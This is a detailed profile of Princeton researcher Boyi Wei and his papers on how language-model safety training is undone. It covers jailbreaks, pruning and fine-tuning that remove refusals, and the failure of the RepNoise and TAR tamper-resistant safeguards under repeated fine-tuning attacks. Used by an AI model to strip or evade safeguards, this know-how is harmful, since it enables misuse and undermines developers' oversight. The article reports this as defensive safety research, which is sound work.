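# Boyi Wei: education, career and research on how easily language models lose their safety training

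## Education, advisers and collaborators at Princeton

Boyi Wei is a doctoral researcher in electrical and computer engineering at Princeton University. He works on the safety of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but other people can undo that training quickly and cheaply, sometimes by accident. Wei studies why the training is so easy to undo and how researchers should test the protections meant to preserve it.

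Wei wrote *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) with Huang and seven other Princeton colleagues. The paper traced the refusals of two chat models to roughly 3 percent of the numbers that make up each model. Researchers already knew that safety training was fragile. The paper gave them a possible explanation that they could measure, though some have since disputed it.

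### Path to Princeton

Little is publicly recorded about Wei's life before Princeton. The fullest university source is the profile *Boyi Wei* from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), which researches digital technology and public policy. It lists him among the centre's graduate students and places his doctorate in the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering. The undated profile doesn't give his undergraduate university or the year he began his doctorate, so both remain unconfirmed here. He had arrived by 2024 at the latest, because the brittleness paper lists Princeton as the affiliation of all nine authors.

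According to that paper's acknowledgements, the Francis Robbins Upton Fellowship, a Princeton engineering award, supported both Wei and his co-author Tinghao Xie at the time. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, provided computing power through its cluster, and a Princeton reading group on language model alignment commented on the work.

CITP describes Wei's interests as the safety alignment of language models and the legal and policy issues around it. His entry in dblp, an online computer science bibliography, includes two 2024 papers that reflect his interest in law and policy. He is first author of a paper on methods for stopping language models from reproducing copyrighted material, and one of 25 authors of a paper arguing that AI risk management should draw on both safety and security.

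### Advisers

CITP lists Peter Henderson as Wei's adviser. Henderson is an assistant professor in computer science and the School of Public and International Affairs, according to Princeton Engineering's *Peter Henderson*. He has a law degree and a doctorate in computer science, both from Stanford, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Peter Henderson*, and his research combines law and computer science. This probably helps explain why Wei, a student in an engineering department, writes about copyright.

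Prateek Mittal, a professor in Wei's department, is a senior co-author on four of the papers Wei published in 2024. Mittal and Henderson also jointly advised Xiangyu Qi, one of Wei's closest collaborators, according to Qi's homepage. CITP does not list Mittal as an adviser to Wei, and co-authorship alone does not show that he was one.

The brittleness paper credits Henderson and Mengdi Wang, another Princeton co-author, with "equal advising". That credit describes who guided a single project, so it does not establish that Wang supervises Wei's doctorate.

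### Collaborators

Wei joined people who had already written papers together. Qi and Xie had shared first authorship of two papers on backdoors, which are hidden flaws that an attacker plants in a model and can trigger later. Qi and Kaixuan Huang had shared first authorship of a paper on images that lead safety-trained models to answer harmful requests, and their co-authors included Henderson, Wang and Mittal. All five were later among the brittleness paper's nine authors.

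Qi came to Princeton's electrical and computer engineering department after a bachelor's degree at Zhejiang University in 2021. Princeton CITP, in *Xiangyu Qi*, describes his subject as the safety and security weaknesses of AI systems and lists a Gordon Y. S. Wu Fellowship and a grant from OpenAI as his support. Both accounts date from his time as a student, so they are not reliable evidence of where he is now. He and Wei wrote four papers together in 2024. Qi is first author and Wei second on the last of these, a study of whether safeguards survive deliberate tampering.

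Yangsibo Huang co-wrote more of Wei's early papers than any other student. As of April 2025, dblp listed six papers by Wei, and only Yangsibo Huang and Henderson were co-authors on all six. Wei, Yangsibo Huang and Kaixuan Huang contributed equally to the brittleness paper and developed its core idea together. A Wallace Memorial Fellowship supported Yangsibo Huang at Princeton during that project.

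Kaixuan Huang co-wrote three of the six papers with Wei. A CV on Huang's website lists degrees in mathematics and computer science from Peking University and a Princeton doctorate in electrical and computer engineering, begun in 2021 and due to end in 2026. Two of Wei's regular co-authors have the surname Huang, so "Huang et al." in this literature can refer to either of them.

Tinghao Xie, who held the same Upton Fellowship as Wei, co-wrote four of the papers. Xie is the first author of one, *SORRY-Bench*, which tests how consistently language models refuse unsafe requests.

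### A namesake in the databases

Anyone who looks Wei up in a publication database will meet at least one other person. The dblp entry contains sixteen items, and only eight of them belong with the research on language models. (Those eight amount to six papers, because dblp counts the preprint and the conference version of two papers separately.)

Seven of the others concern event cameras, which put out a sparse stream of signals instead of recording whole frames at fixed intervals like an ordinary camera. A typical item, *A Label-Free and Non-Monotonic Metric for Evaluating Denoising in Event Cameras* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2024), proposes a way to score how well a program cleans up such a stream. Its third author is also named Boyi Wei. The simplest way to tell the two apart is by their co-authors, since Chenyang Shi and Jing Jin are on all seven event-camera items and none of the language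 model papers.

A Boyi Wei who worked at the University of Science and Technology of China co-wrote *Hardware Acceleration of Sampling Algorithms in Sample and Aggregate Graph Neural Networks* (Gui, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which presents a circuit that speeds up one step in training networks on graph data. Nothing in the paper connects that author with Princeton, so it is not evidence of where the Princeton researcher studied, and this report does not count it among his papers.

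On GitHub, a site for sharing code, Wei describes himself as a doctoral student in Princeton's electrical and computer engineering department and features the code for the brittleness paper. His profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists him as a member of Princeton's Polaris Lab and includes seven papers. The event-camera preprints and the 2022 preprint are not among them, but this is weak evidence that he didn't write them, because the list also omits two papers he wrote with Henderson.

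### How a model learns to refuse

When someone asks a chatbot for five key steps to commit a fraud, a language model writes the answer in small pieces, each about the length of a word. Before each piece, it calculates how probable every possible next piece is. The calculation uses numbers called weights, or parameters, which are set during training and determine how the model behaves. The smaller of the two models in the brittleness paper has about seven billion weights.

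The first and longest stage of training uses vast amounts of text to teach the model to continue a passage plausibly. A plausible continuation of the fraud request is a list of five steps. Suppose that at this stage "Sure" has an 80 percent chance of being the first word of the model's answer, and "Sorry" has a 5 percent chance. Safety alignment then trains the model to decline harmful requests and behave as its developers intend. Developers may show the model examples of good answers, or have people or another AI system rate its answers. After each batch of examples or ratings, a program adjusts the weights slightly to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. After many such adjustments, the two percentages might have switched, and the model now produces a refusal, an answer that declines the request.

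The first few words of an answer determine much of what follows, because the model takes its own opening into account as it continues. If it begins its answer to a harmful request with "Sure", it tends to go on to give the instructions. O'Regan (2025), in *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, a Princeton news article about work that Mittal helped to lead, gives the example of a chatbot that agrees to explain how to steal from a charity. Mittal says in the article that the mechanisms meant to prevent harm "are very fragile".

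Refusing also takes general ability. Wei and colleagues point out that a model has to work out that the fraud request is asking for a sequence of steps, recognise that fraud is illegal and harmful, and then compose a suitable reply. Some of the weights behind a refusal are therefore likely to serve ordinary tasks as well. Researchers call performance on ordinary, harmless tasks utility, and they measure it alongside safety because someone could stop a model from refusing by damaging it until it produces gibberish. That would reveal little about where refusals come from, and the damaged model would be useless for committing fraud.

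A jailbreak is a technique that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks change the wording of the request, such as by adding a string of odd characters that a search program has found to work. Others change how the software picks each word from the model's probabilities. The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model fails to refuse. Brittleness, the word in the title of the 2024 paper, is the tendency of safety alignment to fail after small changes to a model or its inputs.

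### When anyone can change the weights

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, can remove a model's refusals as well as add them. Businesses use it for innocent purposes, such as teaching a model to answer questions about their products, but it changes the same weights that safety alignment changed. In the fraud example, fine-tuning on a modest number of examples in which the model complies with harmful requests could raise the probability of "Sure" again. Before the brittleness paper, Qi and others had reported that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals by accident.

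Pruning changes a model more crudely, by setting chosen weights to zero. Engineers normally prune a model to make it smaller, but Wei and his co-authors prune to learn what particular weights do. If the model stops refusing harmful requests when certain weights are set to zero, but still handles ordinary tasks, those weights were probably contributing to its safety behavior.

How much this matters depends on who holds the weights. When a company keeps them on its own servers, customers send text in and get text back. Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, so closed models are also at risk, but the company can still inspect the training examples, filter the answers, close an account or repair the model. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and change, gives up all of those controls on release. Users can fine-tune or prune their copies in private,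 and the developer cannot recall them.

Wei and his co-authors studied the Llama 2 models, which Meta released both as safety-trained chat models and as base models without the safeguards. They defend publishing their method on the grounds that anyone who wanted an unguarded Llama 2 could already download one. The argument is sound for Llama 2, but it also means that protecting a chat model's weights achieves little while an equally capable base model is available. The case for tamper-resistant safeguards is strongest where no such alternative exists.

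Such safeguards need durability, the ability to survive deliberate changes to a model's weights. Judging durability requires a threat model, a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, has and can do. One threat model might cover a person who can only type requests into a website. Another might cover a person with a full copy of the weights, a few hundred harmful examples and a computer rented for the weekend. A filter on the company's server may hinder the first person, but it has no effect on a downloaded copy of the model.

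## 2024: finding the weights that refusals depend on

In October 2023, four months before the brittleness paper appeared, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reported that training on harmless data could make chat models less safe, a result that was hard to explain. The two papers shared several authors. Qi, Zeng and colleagues briefly trained the smaller Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and helpful answers, then sent it 330 harmful requests and had another model, GPT-4, score the answers for harm. The share that received the worst possible score rose from 0.3 percent to 16.1 percent. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same data raised it from 5.5 percent to 31.8 percent. Other harmless datasets had similar effects.

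Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training, or that training for helpfulness might work against caution. Neither idea explains why a small amount of training does so much damage. Wei and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's weights. If refusals depend on only a small share of the weights, a small change could disable them. They posted their paper in February 2024 and published it that year at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences.

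### Separating refusal from ordinary ability

Wei and colleagues first gave each weight an importance score, which estimates how much the model's behaviour on a set of examples depends on that weight. Engineers developed such scores to decide which weights they could remove without harming a model. Wei and colleagues calculated the scores twice, once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. They then selected the weights that scored high for refusing but not for ordinary tasks.

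Take the request for five steps to commit a fraud. A weight that helps the model work out that the user wants a list would matter for recipes too, so it would score high on both sets and the method would spare it. A weight that mainly helps turn "this is fraud" into "Sorry" would score high only on the refusals. (Real weights rarely have such tidy jobs, and the scores do not reveal what any single weight does.)

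The paper's title also mentions "low-rank modifications", which change patterns that run through many weights at once. A model's weights sit in large grids, and each grid turns one list of numbers into another. Mathematicians can split a grid into simpler grids that add up to the original, each contributing one independent pattern. The number of these patterns is the grid's rank, which is 4,096 in the smaller Llama 2 model. Wei and colleagues looked for the patterns that contribute most to refusals and discounted whatever these shared with the patterns behind ordinary answers. They call the patterns "ranks" and the individual weights "neurons", although other researchers use "neuron" for a whole row or column of weights.

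### What the removals did

The team tested the Llama 2 chat models with about 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They measured attack success on 100 harmful requests and utility on six standard tests of science knowledge, common sense and reading. They sent the harmful requests in plain form, with a string of odd characters attached, and with more randomness in the wording of the model's answers. In the last case, they drew five answers per request and counted an attack as successful if any was harmful.

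The unmodified 7-billion-weight model refused almost every plain request. After the researchers set about 2.4 percent of its weights to zero, it refused only 8 percent of these requests, and its average accuracy on the six utility tests fell from 58 percent to 51 percent. The larger model refused 2 percent of plain requests with about 2.2 percent of its weights set to zero.

Sparing the weights that ordinary tasks need made a large difference to accuracy. When the team removed the top-scoring weights for refusal without sparing any, the smaller model's accuracy fell to about 35 percent. That is no better than random guessing, which would score about 37.5 percent because three of the six tests offer two possible answers and the others usually offer four.

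By the same measure, the fall from 58 to 51 percent looks less trivial, because the model loses about a third of its margin over guessing. In the ICML abstract, the authors wrote that removing the weights compromises safety "without significantly impacting utility". In their October 2024 revision, they changed this to "only mildly impacting utility", which fits the numbers better.

Removing patterns reduced utility less but also weakened refusals of plain requests less. With fewer than 100 of the 4,096 patterns removed (about 2.5 percent), the smaller model kept its accuracy of 58 percent and failed to refuse 71 percent of plain requests. The larger model failed to refuse 91 percent, but only when its accuracy fell to 52 percent. In the reported results, whenever a model failed to refuse more than 90 percent of plain requests, it also lost some ordinary ability.

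Removing fewer weights left a weakness that a safety test using only plain requests could miss. The unmodified 13-billion-weight model refused every request with the odd characters attached. After losing about half a percent of its weights, it failed to refuse 84 percent of those requests but still refused 87 percent of the plain ones.

The researchers also looked for the relevant parts among the model's attention heads, components that help it relate the words of a text to one another. In about half of these heads, a simple classifier could use the internal signals to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with over 95 percent accuracy. But removing the heads that did best on this test weakened refusals less than the main method did at the same level of utility. This suggests that the parts of a model that help it recognise a harmful request need not be the parts that make it refuse.

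### The freezing experiment

If refusals depend on a few weights, one defence would be to freeze those weights during later training. The team tested this by fine-tuning the smaller model on ordinary Alpaca examples with increasing shares of its weights frozen, starting with those most important for refusal. The table shows the attack success rate on plain requests after fine-tuning.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
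|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped when the training was very light. With 100 examples it achieved almost nothing, even though the researchers had frozen two-thirds of the model, many times more than the 3 percent that they had identified as critical. (The 94 percent is far above the 16 percent that Qi and colleagues found with the same model and dataset. Qi's team counted only answers with the worst harm score, while Wei's counted any answer without a recognisable refusal, so the two figures are not comparable.)

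The pruning tests show that, before fine-tuning, the model needs certain weights to refuse, but the freezing test shows that fine-tuning can remove refusals even when those weights are kept unchanged. The sparsity of these weights therefore cannot fully explain the loss of refusals. Drawing on earlier research on toxic language, Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways that bypass the safety mechanism, though they did not look for such pathways directly.

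Wei and his co-authors conclude that the sparsity of safety-critical weights may explain why safety alignment is brittle. They have good evidence for this in the case of pruning, but their own experiment counts against the simplest version of the explanation for harmless fine-tuning, that it weakens safety by happening to damage the few critical weights.

Later researchers have disagreed about freezing. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, point to two studies that reported that freezing the parts linked to safety does preserve it. Those studies froze whole layers or whole rows and columns instead of single weights. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the full procedure that one study used to locate its layers, so the question is still open.

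### Are they always the same weights?

Li and colleagues also tested whether the 2024 method selects the same weights when it is given different harmful requests. They ran it with ten sets of requests on four models, including both of the original Llama 2 models. They measured overlap as the number of weights that all ten runs selected divided by the number that at least one run selected. After they subtracted the weights that ordinary tasks need, the overlap was between 15 and 37 percent, depending on the model and the scoring method. Runs that used requests on similar topics tended to select more of the same weights.

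Ten random selections of a few percent each would share almost no weights, so the method is detecting something real. But much of what it selects depends on the examples. Li and colleagues did not test whether removing each of the ten selections would disable refusals equally well. If it would, the 3 percent is the size of one set of weights whose removal is sufficient. There may be many such sets, so the selected weights would not show where refusals are located in general. The dependence on examples also weakens the brittleness paper's proposal that developers could use sparsity to measure how brittle a model's safety is, because they would first have to agree on which examples to use.

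The low-rank half of the paper has faced a related challenge. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied five Llama and Qwen models. They identified the main patterns of change that separate each safety-trained model from its base version, then fine-tuned the model on maths problems mixed with harmful examples. Removing the part of the fine-tuning changes that lay along those patterns reduced harmfulness, but also reduced the gains in maths. Removing random patterns reduced harmfulness about as much, with a smaller loss of maths ability. They conclude that safety is entangled with general learning.

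They skipped Wei and colleagues' central step of first discounting the patterns that ordinary tasks use, so this is not a failed replication. It is a stronger objection to the hope that a defender could find and protect a "safety part" of the model, which the freezing experiment had already given reason to doubt. The scoring method remains in use, and a 2026 study of how models produce harmful answers adapts it.

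### Wei's share, the limits and the case for publishing

According to the paper's contribution statement, Wei led the key experiments and made the figures. He and Yangsibo Huang programmed one of the two scoring methods and the step that separates refusal from utility. Kaixuan Huang programmed the other scoring method and the low-rank version, and worked with Wei on measuring how far the weights for safety and utility overlap. Yangsibo Huang and Tinghao Xie ran the freezing experiment. Wei and the two Huangs led the writing.

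Wei and co-authors acknowledge that they studied only one family of models and that models with different training might behave differently. Few strongly safety-trained models were publicly available at the time. The percentages are 2024 findings about models that Meta released in 2023, and they may not hold for current models.

The authors' method of detecting refusals has a limitation they do not list. Their program searched each answer for key phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted any answer without one as a successful attack, so nonsense could count as compliance. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, later compared automatic judges with human ones. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 100 means perfect agreement, keyword matching scored 37, while a small language model trained for the job scored 81. Their comparison included translated and encoded requests,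 which are harder to judge, so keyword matching may have done better on the plain English requests in the brittleness paper. The utility tests are some evidence that the pruned models still worked, but they consist of questions with fixed answers, so they can't show whether a pruned model could write usable instructions for a crime.

A method for finding the weights behind refusals could also help someone remove them. The authors note that Llama 2 was already available without safeguards, and argue that exposing the weakness will encourage developers to build stronger protections. They add that their method does not make jailbreaking much cheaper, because fine-tuning is already cheap. Their table supports this, since fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples did as much damage as the pruning.

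### Copyright and refusal benchmarks

Wei's other main project of 2024 also involved removing one behaviour while keeping the rest. In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) asked whether a developer could stop a finished model from reproducing a particular book or article. Wei shared first authorship with Weijia Shi of the University of Washington and Yangsibo Huang. The paper appeared in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2024, another of the field's main conferences.

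Authors and publishers had sued several AI companies over copyrighted text. A model can reproduce this material because it memorised the text in training or has just retrieved it from a database or the web. Copyright does not cover facts, so a good method would stop a model from copying a news article but still let it answer a question such as who founded Apple. The team's benchmark, CoTaEval, measures how closely a model's output resembles the protected text, how well the model still answers questions about that text, how capable it remains in general and how fast it runs.

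The table shows results for a Llama 2 model that the researchers had made memorise news articles. The first column shows how often each method beat a randomly chosen other method at avoiding text similar to the articles. The second gives a score out of 100 for answers to factual questions about the articles.

| Method | Avoids copying | Keeps the facts | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 19.6% | 40.5 | 1.00 |
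| Written instruction not to infringe copyright | 54.1% | 33.4 | 1.00 |
| Filter that blocks exact matches | 24.8% | 36.2 | 0.94 |
| Random noise in the choice of words | 28.9% | 3.3 | 0.99 |
| Steering away from the protected text | 41.7% | 40.5 | 0.53 |
| Best of four "unlearning" methods | 66.2% | 28.3 | 1.00 |

No method did best on every measure. Unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget, was the best at preventing copying, but the model lost many of the facts and its score on a test of general conversation roughly halved. The filter missed copies that contained a misspelling or an extra space. Steering kept the facts only because it was usually inactive during the factual questions. When the researchers simulated the worst case by keeping it always active, the score fell from 40.5 to 5.7.

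How well the simple written instruction worked depended on the model. When the protected news text came from retrieval, it was the best method for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, with a rate of 59 percent. For the 70-billion-weight version, its rate was 28 percent, compared with 63 percent for the filter. On the project's web page, *Copyright and Language Models*, the team says that its datasets are fairly small and that similarity scores can only indicate a possible copyright problem. A court would have to decide whether a given output infringes copyright.

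Wei had a smaller part in SORRY-Bench, as the eighth of sixteen authors. Older collections of unsafe requests had many about fraud and few about self-harm, so Xie and colleagues assembled a more balanced set of 440, with ten for each of 44 topics, and tested 56 models on it. Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 complied with fewer than 10 percent of the requests, while eight models complied with more than half. The largest Llama 2 chat model complied with 12 percent and its Llama 3 successor with 35 percent. The brittleness results come from the Llama 2 chat family, which was stricter than most of the models tested.

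## Late 2024 and 2025: testing safeguards against determined attackers

In the same year as the brittleness paper, other researchers published safeguards that they believed would survive changes to a model's weights. Wei's next major project was to test whether those safeguards worked.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated the developers' tests of two of the new safeguards with small variations. Each safeguard failed under some of these variations. Qi and Wei contributed equally to the paper, which the team posted in December 2024 and published in 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, another of the field's main conferences. An OpenAI grant and his Princeton fellowship supported Wei's part.

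The question also mattered to governments, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had begun to suggest durable safeguards as one way to manage the risks of open-weight models. An inflated claim could therefore end up in policy. Nicholas Carlini, one of the paper's co-authors at Google, had been breaking published defences against deceptive inputs since at least 2017. Qi and colleagues say in their conclusion that they hope open-weight safeguards will not fail as those defences did.

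### Two safeguards and their claims

Domenic Rosati and colleagues had proposed Representation Noising, or RepNoise, which trains a model until harmful questions produce internal signals close to random noise. They reported that their model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but acknowledged that more aggressive fine-tuning could break the defense.

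Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR begins with a similar scrambling of dangerous knowledge, then trains the model against simulated attacks. It simulates a short fine-tuning attack, checks how much the attack recovered, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. It repeats this hundreds of times. Each simulated attack lasts 64 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. In the first version of the paper, the team reported testing the safeguard against 28 attacks and found that it resisted some lasting up to 5,000 steps.

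Their main measure was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a multiple-choice test. It covers expert knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security that is close to dangerous knowledge but not itself dangerous. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25 percent. The unprotected Llama 3 model that the TAR team started from scores about 70 percent on the biosecurity questions. A successful safeguard should lower that to about 25 percent and keep it there during an attack.

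Qi and colleagues chose these two safeguards because their authors had clearly stated what kind of attacker they assumed and what would count as failure. Vaguer claims would have been harder to refute. The team kept mostly to attacks that the original authors had claimed their safeguards could withstand. They used only fine-tuning and left out pruning, the method of the brittleness paper.

### The same attacks with different results

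Fine-tuning software normally shuffles its training examples, so two runs of the same attack can end differently. The original RepNoise code had shuffling turned off. Qi and colleagues turned it on, changed nothing else and ran each attack five times. At two of the three training intensities they tried, the most successful run left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected model after the same attack.

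TAR did no better when Qi and colleagues tested it. The TAR paper had reported that two attacks failed completely and that a third raised the biosecurity score to about 45 percent. Qi and colleagues ran each of the three attacks five times, and the best run of each exceeded 60 percent.

The published results fell within the range of the five runs, so they were genuine. But a single run is a poor guide to security. Someone attacking a downloaded model can run the attack several times and keep the copy that works, so the attack's best result in five runs is a better measure of the risk than the average or the first result.

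Attacks on both safeguards also became more reliable when the team replaced the original training code with widely used standard software. Small changes to the training settings made attacks on TAR succeed consistently. Qi and colleagues suspected that TAR worked partly by making the start of fine-tuning unstable, so that an attack damaged the model before recovering anything. An attacker who knows this can try to make the training more stable.

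The team got past an early TAR model without fine-tuning it. The model scored about 25 percent when the questions arrived as plain text, but above 45 percent when the researchers put the same questions in Llama 3's ordinary chat format and judged the full written answers. A newer TAR model no longer had this weakness, but it was less likely to answer harmless biology questions. TAR also reduced performance on ordinary tasks beyond those its authors had tested, and made the model answer some harmful requests that the original would have refused.

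### Hidden or removed?

Both safeguards were supposed to remove harmful information from the model. Qi and colleagues proposed checking this by fine-tuning the model on unrelated material, which shouldn't bring the information back if it is really gone.

Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model largely recovered its biosecurity score after training on text that its designers had wanted it to remember, which should not have contained the material it was meant to forget. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between ETH Zurich and Princeton, had likewise concluded that current unlearning methods largely hide hazardous knowledge instead of erasing it.

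A low score on a multiple-choice test like WMDP is therefore weak evidence that a model has forgotten the material. The model might be unable to pick the right letter but still able to explain the answer in its own words.

### What a safeguard's authors should claim

Qi and colleagues illustrate a more careful claim with the ratings given to household safes. A "TL-15" rating means only that a safe can withstand an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. They argue that developers should likewise state which changes to a model their safeguard can withstand, then test it with attacks designed specifically to defeat it. They also recommend repeating each attack with different random shuffles and measuring safety and usefulness in several ways.

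In this comparison, a burglar has 15 minutes because somebody might come home, but no one will interrupt an attacker who has downloaded a model. A durability rating would therefore have to describe the cost and skill an attack requires more than the time it takes.

Qi and colleagues also criticised the use of averages, because the worst result is more informative for security. Of TAR's 28 test attacks in biosecurity, 20 applied the same basic approach to the same dataset with different settings. A common form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources largely defeated TAR, as Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves reported, but it made up only two of the 28 attacks and so had little effect on the average.

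Qi and colleagues say that the two methods may still make attacks harder for some attackers, and that preventing the accidental loss of refusals during ordinary fine-tuning would be real progress. They object to a broad claim based on narrow tests. Their own evidence covers only two safeguards, each on a single Llama model, so it shows that the original tests could mislead but not that every safeguard of this type will fail.

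### The TAR team's reply

Tamirisa and colleagues revised their paper and thanked Qi, Wei, Carlini, Mittal and Henderson for useful discussions. They confirmed that TAR's protection varied from run to run at 1,000 steps and traced this to a fault in the shuffling software, which had ignored their instructions and used a default order. The test attacks had therefore presented examples only in orders the model had already been trained against. The team found that the weakness to chat formatting came from a different mistake. A dataset they had used to preserve the model's ordinary abilities contained a lot of the material they wanted it to forget. The weakness disappeared when they cleaned the data and trained new models.

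They reduced their main claim from thousands of steps to hundreds but maintained that progress is possible. In the revised tests, which used 26 biosecurity attacks that mostly lasted 500 steps, the TAR model scored an average of 35.2 percent after an attack, compared with 70.5 percent for the unprotected model and between 61 and 66 percent for the other safeguards they tested. TAR also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 67.3 to 54.7 percent.

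Tamirisa and colleagues also fixed a known weakness. One type of attack had broken earlier versions of TAR, raising the biosecurity score to 58.7 percent. After they added a short version of that attack to the rehearsals, the score reached only 29.7 percent. This is good evidence that TAR can improve, but it also suggests that TAR's protection depends on whether the defender has thought of the attack, which is close to what Qi and colleagues had said.

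The two teams end up disagreeing less than their first papers suggest. Both accept that TAR is unreliable at 1,000 steps, and the revised results are good evidence that it is much harder to undo than its rivals at 500. But the headline figure is an average, and 500 steps is not much work for an attacker. Another team later ran attacks of about 10,000 steps on a model of similar size in roughly 17 hours, using two high-end chips. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) reported that defences against fine-tuning were still easy to defeat.

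### Leaving the knowledge out

The team that ran those longer attacks, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), tried in *Deep Ignorance* to stop models from learning harmful information, whereas RepNoise and TAR try to suppress it after a model has learned it. The researchers, most of them from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats from the training data. Their stricter filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main training stage. In a more selective version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones.

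The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (word-sized pieces) of text related to biological threats. The team describes this as more than ten times better than existing safeguards added after training, and found no loss of unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, a test that RepNoise and TAR had failed, did not bring the missing knowledge back, but it quickly undid the safeguard that O'Brien and colleagues used for comparison.

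They did not run TAR themselves, explaining that it was expensive and delicate and citing the findings of Qi and colleagues among their reasons. Their comparison therefore doesn't directly show how much better filtering is than the revised TAR.

O'Brien and colleagues also noticed a flaw in WMDP, the test that all these teams used. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of its biosecurity questions right, so they used subsets of questions that are harder to answer with such shortcuts. The flaw weakens one result in the durability paper, because shortcuts might partly explain the early TAR model's score of just over 45 percent in chat format. The recoveries to above 60 percent are harder to explain this way.

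A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the request or connects the model to a search tool. None of the safeguards in the study, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information. Developers have to filter the data before training, so filtering cannot protect a model that is already trained. It would probably do little about requests like the fraud one described earlier, because many innocent tasks require a model to know how people deceive one another.

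### Models trained on biological data

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) also tested filtering on models that learn patterns from biological data, such as genetic sequences, much as a language model learns from text. Scientists use these models in medical and biological research, but someone might also misuse them to design dangerous viruses.

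According to the title page of the October 2025 paper, Wei was affiliated with both Princeton and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, and did the work while at Scale AI. He and Zora Che contributed equally. Their co-authors included Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, who had jointly advised the TAR project, so people from the two groups evidently worked together despite the dispute over TAR.

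The team examined Evo 2, an open-weight model whose developers had excluded data on viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms. They built three kinds of test to measure how well a model predicts the genetic sequences of such viruses, the effects of mutations, and the severity of the disease a virus causes.

Fine-tuning quickly restored some of what the developers had excluded. Evo 2 became good at predicting sequences from viruses that were absent from the fine-tuning data but closely related to those in it. Progress was slower with more distant relatives, and in one case the researchers found no significant improvement. On the mutation test, fine-tuning raised the average correlation between Evo 2's predictions and laboratory measurements from 0.03 to 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking. The researchers could also extract predictions about mutations and severity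 from the internal signals of the original model, without fine-tuning.

Wei and colleagues conclude that filtering can fail and that developers shouldn't rely on it alone. They acknowledge that they tested only one model, that their data on severity came from one type of virus, and that a correlation of 0.16 is modest. They also state that their results do not show that Evo 2 poses a real-world threat.

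This seems to conflict with *Deep Ignorance* only because the two teams tested different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked language models about facts and methods, and a model that wasn't trained on a particular fact usually can't infer it from other text. Related viruses, by contrast, have similar genetic sequences, so a model can infer much about one from another. This would explain why Evo 2 recovered so quickly with close relatives and so slowly with distant ones. Wei and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that filtering is more robust in language models.

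O'Brien and colleagues also had a stronger comparison, because they trained filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model and could measure the filter's effect. Wei and colleagues had no unfiltered version of Evo 2. They compared the filtered model with a model trained on proteins and an ordinary language model that had never been trained on genetic sequences. Their results show that useful signals remain in Evo 2, but not how many more there would have been without the filter.

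### Testing what an attacker could build

The durability paper examined whether a safeguard survives an attacker's changes. Wei also considered such changes when assessing a model's abilities, in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in the NeurIPS 2025 datasets and benchmarks track. He and Benedikt Stroebl, also at Princeton, contributed equally. The paper concerns agents, systems that let a language model take a series of actions with software tools.

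Safety testers usually measure an agent's hacking ability with little or no change to the agent they receive. Wei and colleagues argue that this understates the risk, because an attacker can keep improving the agent after the test. Hacking is especially suited to such improvement because it is usually obvious whether an attempt has worked, so an agent can learn from its own successes without expert help. The possible profits can also justify the expense of improving the agent.

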